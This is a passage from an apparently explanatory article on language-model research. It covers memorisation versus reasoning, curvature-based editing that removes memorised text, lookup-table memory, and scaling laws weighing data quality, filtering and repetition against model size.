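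Earlier studies had found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because a small change to the parameters can ruin an exact recitation. But each example is sensitive to changes in different directions. Suppose 1,000 passages each depend on a separate direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the rest. Averaged over all the passages, each of these directions has a curvature of only 0.1. A direction that all the passages depend on, with a curvature of 5 for each, has an average curvature of 5. The directions used for recitation should therefore have much lower average curvature than the shared ones.

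A language model has too many parameters to measure the curvature in every direction exactly, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each grid of parameters W, they recorded the inputs a and the gradients g, which show how the loss would respond to a change in each output. The approximation is:

curvature of W ≈ G ⊗ A, where G is the average of ggᵀ and A is the average of aaᵀ

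The symbol ⊗ means that every output direction from G is paired with every input direction from A. A pair's curvature is the average squared gradient along its output direction multiplied by the average squared input along its input direction. Merullo and colleagues rewrote W as a sum of these pairs and ranked them by curvature. They kept the highest-ranked pairs that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

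They applied this edit to three of the 32 feed-forward layers in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They used known memorised passages to choose the layers, but the edit itself did not require a list of passages to remove. The edit reduced the share of memorised test passages that the model could recite from nearly all to 3.4 per cent. For famous quotations, the figure fell to 16 per cent. Loss on ordinary text rose by about a quarter of a bit per token.

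| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit barely affected logic, but it harmed mathematics more than factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model could still plan the solution, writing out exactly the same steps as the original, but it added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder test, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score barely changed.

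The model may have memorised common sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that it rarely uses for other text. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which, because both would depend on directions that are flat on average. The edit damaged recall of rarer kinds of fact the most. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 per cent, but the model could still name a country's largest city about as well as before.

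These results are hard to reconcile with the experiments on experts. In the edited model, mathematics behaved like recall, but in Nakamura and colleagues' models, extra storage improved recall and eventually harmed mathematics. A possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that word problems require both planning and calculation, and that too many experts mainly harm the planning.

The same method gives more direct evidence that memorised errors can do harm. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10 per cent of its training pictures. Editing two layers reduced the share of these mislabelled pictures to which it gave the random label from 82 to 3.5 per cent, and it then labelled 66.5 per cent of them correctly. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The classifier had therefore learned enough to recognise most of the mislabelled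 pictures, but the memorised labels had kept it from using what it had learned.

### When memorising helps and when it narrows a model

Removing memorised errors can improve a finished model, but this does not mean that the model would have learned better without memorising anything. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues argue that memorisation can support abstraction. Their larger OLMo models learned rare tasks by retaining more from each example.

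Other work also finds that recall and general ability can coexist. *Memory Dial* (2026) compares models that differed only in how strongly training pushed them to memorise. Those pushed harder recalled their training examples more exactly and performed about as well on new examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can learn a new task without losing earlier skills only if it has enough capacity. Its experiments suggest that spare capacity also protects abilities other than recall, although most used models with at most 46 million parameters.

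Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can harm a model in ways that may not show up in ordinary test scores. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 mathematics problems with written solutions. They compared the model after three passes through the data with the model after ten.

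The model's accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, rising from 75.6 to 76.4 per cent. But its loss on the reference solutions rose by about 2.2 bits per token, which means it gave those solutions a much lower probability than before. Both can happen because a problem usually has several valid solutions, and a model can reach the right answer through one of them while giving very low probabilities to all the others.

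The longer training made the model less flexible. When Ruan and colleagues added a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together", average accuracy was 72.4 per cent after ten passes over the training data and 74.1 per cent after three. On six less familiar sets of problems, it was 58.1 per cent after ten passes and 60.2 per cent after three. When the models could try each problem three or more times, the one with less training was also more likely to solve it at least once, because its answers varied more. These differences are small, and the model with more training did better on one of the six sets.

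Adjusting more parameters made the loss on the reference solutions rise further, so it did encourage memorisation. Ruan and colleagues partly reversed this problem by averaging the parameters of the two models, which raised accuracy to 78.5 per cent on GSM8K and 61.4 per cent on the less familiar problems. Another remedy was to multiply the loss on each token by one minus the probability that the model gave it, so that training put less weight on tokens the model already predicted well. This kept accuracy on the less familiar problems from falling between the third and tenth passes.

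### Moving recall into a lookup table

If recall and reasoning compete for the same parameters, giving recall its own storage should help both. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, tested this with Engram, a large lookup table added to a mixture-of-experts model. The model uses the last two or three tokens to fetch rows from the table, multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the result fits the context, and adds the product to its activations. This number tends to be high at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great".

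Cheng and colleagues first fixed the total and active parameters and varied the split of inactive parameters between experts and the table. The best split gave the table 20 to 25 per cent and lowered the loss by only about 0.8 per cent, but a model that gave the table 60 per cent still did about as well as one with no table.

They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens, all with 3.8 billion active parameters. One had no table. Another replaced some of its experts with a table of 5.7 billion parameters, and a third had a table of 18.5 billion. The scores are percentages:

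| Test | No table, 26.7 billion parameters | Smaller table, 26.7 billion | Larger table, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

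The smaller table improved reasoning more than factual recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table freeing more layers for reasoning, since the early layers no longer have to piece together the meaning of a phrase such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" over several steps. In support, they found that the activations in layer 5 of the model with a table were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without one. They measured similarity with CKA, which can give misleading scores.

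The larger table directly tests extra storage, because it added 12.8 billion parameters without adding computation. The model improved at recall and word problems, did not change at competition mathematics and got worse at programming. It had fewer than 7 tokens per total parameter, well below the ratio at which Nakamura and colleagues' models did best on word problems. Extra storage therefore does not have to harm reasoning, at least when it is added as a table rather than as more experts.

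When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained model, the model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table holds most of the model's factual knowledge. But the other layers may store many of the facts and need the table's help in recognising names to retrieve them. Switching off the table could also disrupt other abilities, because the model had never trained without it.

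Other designs separate the two more completely. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) combines a small model with a large bank of parameters and fetches only the part relevant to each text. The small model learns from every document, but documents on other subjects seldom overwrite rare facts in the bank. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) trains the memory as a separate model and reports that pairing a smaller base model with a larger memory gives a clear advantage.

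*HRM-Text* (2026) presents a compact model that scores well on GSM8K and MATH but lacks the broad factual knowledge of models trained on trillions of tokens. The paper suggests adding a separate store of facts to such a model but does not test this.

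## Can better data replace parameters?

Developers can improve a model by making it larger, collecting more text, or cleaning the text they already have. Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training data, give a rough estimate of how much one of these options can substitute for another. They suggest that more or better data can replace many parameters, but only up to a limit, and that extra parameters can make up for only a limited amount of bad data.

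### Exchange rates between data and size

The usual scaling law for N parameters and D training tokens dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it to the losses of more than 400 language models:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, quote one version of the fit, with A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7, b = 0.28 and E = 1.69. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens then has a loss of:

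0.354 + 0.536 + 1.69 = 2.58 nats per token

The first number is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the second is the loss added by its limited data. Neither can fall below zero, which limits how far one can replace the other. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 20 billion tokens would reduce the loss by only 0.354. A model with 250 million parameters could match the original model's loss if it had about 122 billion tokens, but a model with fewer than about 66 million parameters could not match it with any amount of data. In this example, more data can therefore replace at most about 93 per cent of the parameters.

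### Adding data quality to the law

The law treats all tokens as equally useful. Subramanyam and colleagues add a quality score Q, which is 1 for clean data and lower for corrupted data:

L = A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^c) + E

Under this formula, D corrupted tokens are worth only D × Q^k clean ones, an amount called the effective data. The law raises effective data to the power b, so the exponent on Q in the loss formula is c = b × k. It is easy to confuse c with k, but c is much smaller because b is only about 0.3 to 0.4.

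To test the formula, Subramanyam and colleagues trained small models on web text and on English-German translation. For the web text, they corrupted up to half of the passages by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. Q was the share of passages left intact. With 100 million training tokens, lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 raised the test loss from 4.40 to 4.70. With 10 billion tokens, the same change raised the loss only from 3.58 to 3.67. This is in line with the formula's prediction that corruption does less damage when data is plentiful.

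The fitted value of c was about 0.40 for web text and 0.17 for translation. Theory suggests exponents of 1 or more, so Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models tolerate corruption better than theory predicts. But the theoretical values apply to k, not c. Dividing each c by its fitted b gives a k of about 1.0 for web text and 0.7 for translation, so the web-text result matches the lower end of the theory. With k = 1, the effective data is the clean share of the passages, which means the corrupted passages added almost nothing but did little further harm.

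These experiments leave much of the formula untested. Each task used only one model size, so they cannot show whether larger models cope better with corruption. Random tokens are also easier to recognise as errors than plausible false statements.

### How many parameters would undo corrupted labels?

Some kinds of error are more damaging. Suppose each example has one of two labels, and a share η of the labels are flipped at random. Each flipped label cancels out a correct one, which leaves a net signal of 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, so with Q = 1 − η:

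effective data = D × (2Q − 1)²

(Subramanyam and colleagues approximate this factor as Q². For nearly clean data it is closer to Q⁴: at Q = 0.9 the factor is 0.64, while Q² is 0.81 and Q⁴ is 0.66.)

The table applies this formula to the model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The last column shows how much larger the model would have to be to return to a loss of 2.58 on the corrupted data.

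| Labels corrupted | Effective tokens | Rise in loss | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.2 billion | 0.03 | 1.3 times as many |
| 10% | 12.8 billion | 0.07 | 1.9 times as many |
| 20% | 7.2 billion | 0.18 | 7.8 times as many |
| 25% | 5.0 billion | 0.25 | about 40 times as many |
| 30% | 3.2 billion | 0.36 | no number is enough |

At about 30 per cent corruption, loss rises by more than 0.354, the most that extra parameters can recover. More data can still offset this rise, even if it is equally corrupted. The model would need 1.6 times as many tokens at 10 per cent corruption and 6.25 times as many at 30 per cent.

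This is only an illustration, because it applies a result about two-way classification to language modelling. A wrong token can be any of thousands of alternatives, so errors cancel correct tokens less neatly than in two-way classification. With k = 1, as in the web-text experiment, 10 per cent corruption raises the loss by only 0.016, and about 15 per cent more parameters would undo that increase. Adding parameters could no longer undo the increase once corruption reached 84 per cent, far more than Subramanyam and colleagues tested.

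The larger entries in the table may also be too optimistic about parameters. The law adds the costs of limited size and limited data separately, so it predicts that losing a given amount of data hurts all models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found otherwise when they trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. Having less data cost the larger models more. This makes sense, because a very small model cannot use all the information in either dataset. Xu and colleagues propose a law that combines the two costs before raising them to a power:

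L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of unique tokens, and ρ controls how sharply the main limit changes from model size to data. The law builds on the idea that networks learn skills in order of frequency. Xu and colleagues fitted both laws to the smaller datasets and used them to predict the losses at 400 million tokens. The typical error was 0.006 for their law and 0.031 for the older one.

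### Should a developer filter or repeat?

Filtering improves the average quality of a dataset but makes it smaller. If training needs more tokens than the filter leaves, the developer has to repeat them. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula in 2023 for what repeated text is worth:

effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repeats lose their value. With R* set to 15 for illustration, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, and 40 passes are worth only 15. The total never exceeds 16, however many passes follow.

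A strict filter is therefore best for a short training run, and a looser one for a long run. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed this with models that match images to captions. A common filter kept the best 10 per cent of 128 million image-caption pairs. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered set were 7.5 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the full set. Beyond about 450 million examples, the full set was better, because the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times. These models learn by comparing pairs with one another, so the crossover point does not apply to language models.

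Careful training can postpone the crossover. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained for ten passes on a strictly filtered web dataset did better than models trained for one pass on the ten-times-larger dataset it came from. The result depended on stronger weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the weight decay raised the average score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. One pass over fresh, equally strictly filtered text gave 0.550, so repeated text was still less effective than new text.

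Mohri reached nearly the opposite conclusion by letting every model train for as long as it kept improving. Mohri started with 670 million tokens of raw web text, and the strictest filter kept only 2.1 per cent of it, or about 14 million tokens. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text. A model with 15 million parameters did better on the text kept by most of the filters, and there was no sign that more training would change this.

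The two results are compatible because Fang and colleagues compared datasets at a fixed training budget. They expect heavily repeated filtered text to lose its advantage when data is much scarcer than computing power. Mohri estimates that training on all 240 trillion tokens of a raw web archive would beat training on a standard filtered subset only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times Mohri's estimate for the largest current pre-training runs, though Mohri extrapolated the threshold from pools of at most 10 billion tokens. For now, filtering remains worthwhile at full scale.

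Mohri also suggests that raw web text does so little harm to large models because most of it is irrelevant rather than false. In a small check of web pages related to astronomy exam questions, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Large models can learn to treat irrelevant text separately, but they can't do this with a false statement that looks like a true one.

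### Large models on little data

A developer who has used all the available text can only try to get more from it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied this with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computing power. With the usual settings, the models overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

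Much stronger weight decay fixed the problem. For the largest models, the best value was about 30 times the usual one. With this setting, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, following this formula, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The best loss with the usual weight decay was about 3.75. The formula predicts that a model with 1 billion parameters is within 0.05 of the loss limit for any single model, so adding parameters soon stops helping when there is so little text.

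This experiment also suggests that a network can generalise without first running out of capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model could store about 5 billion bits, while its training text carries only about 1 billion, even at 5 bits per token. The model had room to store all of that text, yet when regularisation and a limited number of passes reduced memorisation, it predicted new text better than the smaller models did.

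Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better still. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the formula predicts for a single model of any size. By extrapolation, averaging an unlimited number of very large models would give a loss of 3.17. The usual method would need about five times as much text to match that.

Kim and colleagues then used eight of the 300-million-parameter models to generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of the original and generated text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on the original text alone and 3.32 for the eight models together. Better data replaced parameters here, since one model kept most of the benefit of eight, but the eight models had to exist first to produce that data.

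Later work has refined this approach. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting to the older law. Repeated tokens count as fresh ones in the data term, but the loss also rises by:

P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty is larger for larger models, yet the law favours a larger model trained for fewer passes. Training compute is proportional to N × (1 + R) × U, so a fixed compute budget on a fixed dataset fixes N × (1 + R), which equals N + N × R. N × R therefore shrinks as the model grows.

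Lovelace and colleagues tested a more detailed version of their law against Muennighoff and colleagues' law. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, their law predicted that a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes over the data would do best, while Muennighoff and colleagues' law predicted 950 million parameters and seven passes. The larger model reached a loss of 2.88, compared with 2.96 for the smaller one. Strong weight decay reduced P by about 70 per cent.

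Other changes to training bring smaller gains. Xu and colleagues trained their models on both the original text and copies with random tokens hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that when data is repeated, it works better to update the parameters after smaller batches of text than usual. All of these experiments used models and datasets far smaller than those of leading developers.

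### Training a small model for a very long time

More often, developers want a small model because it is cheap to run, so they train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The scaling law predicts that the loss will keep falling, though more slowly, but the extra training can make the model worse after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse after fine-tuning than its checkpoint at 2.3 trillion. They found that longer pre-training makes the parameters more sensitive to later changes.

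Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, so this may be a hidden drawback of replacing parameters with data. The point at which harm begins may depend on the training method and on how much fine-tuning changes the model, so the OLMo example, at 3,000 tokens per parameter, does not give a general limit. Liquid AI trained LFM2.5-350M on far more, about 80,000 tokens per parameter.

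### Could a billion parameters be enough?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks poor data is a major reason models are so large. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called a typical training document garbage and said that "we have to build really big models to compress all that". In his view, most of a model's parameters serve as memory, which may even distract from reasoning. He suggested using capable models to reduce the training data to what helps with thinking. A "cognitive core" of about a billion parameters, probably trained on a larger model's outputs, could then reason well and look up facts it didn't know.

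Some evidence suggests that poor data requires larger models. When Mohri added documents with shuffled words to the training text, the 15-million-parameter model got worse, while models with at least 330 million parameters eventually benefited in most cases. But larger models also had lower losses even when Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues trained them on a strictly filtered web dataset.

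The measured gains from filtering are also much smaller than Karpathy's argument requires. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares ways of selecting text from a lightly filtered web collection. Choosing documents that resemble the questions in ten standard tests gave the same scores on those tests with 4.7 times less computing power. If a developer splits that reduction equally between model size and data, the model can be about 2.2 times smaller, far short of the 1,000-fold reduction needed to go from a trillion parameters to a billion. On 39 other tests, the model trained on the selected text did slightly worse than one trained with an ordinary quality filter.

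Small models are most clearly limited in how many facts they can store. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 2 billion bits of facts that are repeated often enough in training. A 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, cited by Gan and colleagues, also found that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size. Cleaner data can bring a model closer to this limit and change which facts it stores, but an arbitrary date takes the same number of bits to store however well the text is written.

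*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports tests of 7-billion-parameter models in which an ordinary quality filter raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, from 54.6 to 63.1 per cent. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, were almost the same without the filter (43.8 per cent) and with it (43.4 per cent). In shorter training runs, text chosen to resemble TriviaQA questions gave 48.8 per cent on TriviaQA and 42.2 per cent on MMLU, while text chosen to resemble MMLU questions gave 25.3 per cent on TriviaQA and 53.0 per cent on MMLU. Data selection can therefore improve recall, but in these runs the text that was best for one test was considerably worse for the other.

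Bojie Li's comparison of released models showed a similar split. Newer models were better than older models of the same size at science questions, but not at recalling obscure facts. This fits Karpathy's expectation that reasoning can improve without more parameters, although the improvement may come from better training methods as well as better data.

Karpathy accepts the limit on facts because the core would look them up, but it is less certain that the core could reason without them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that knowledge hinders thinking or that it can be fully separated from intelligence. Karpathy agrees that a core would need some basic knowledge, because it could not think effectively if it had to look everything up.

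The experiments on recall and reasoning partly support both sides. HRM-Text is good at mathematics without broad knowledge, but removing the parameters that OLMo 2 used for recitation also harmed its arithmetic. Removing the memory from a core might therefore also remove abilities that seem to be pure reasoning.

Karpathy also overstates how readily models memorise, at least in ordinary pre-training. He said in the interview that a model can recite a random sequence after training on it once or twice, but Wei and colleagues found barely a trace of texts that appeared only once. Most junk documents therefore probably take up little permanent storage.

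None of these experiments tests a billion-parameter core directly. A direct test would require training models of several sizes on the same carefully selected text, giving each the same tool for looking up facts, and testing them on unfamiliar problems. If the larger models were still much better, poor data could not be the main reason models need to be large.
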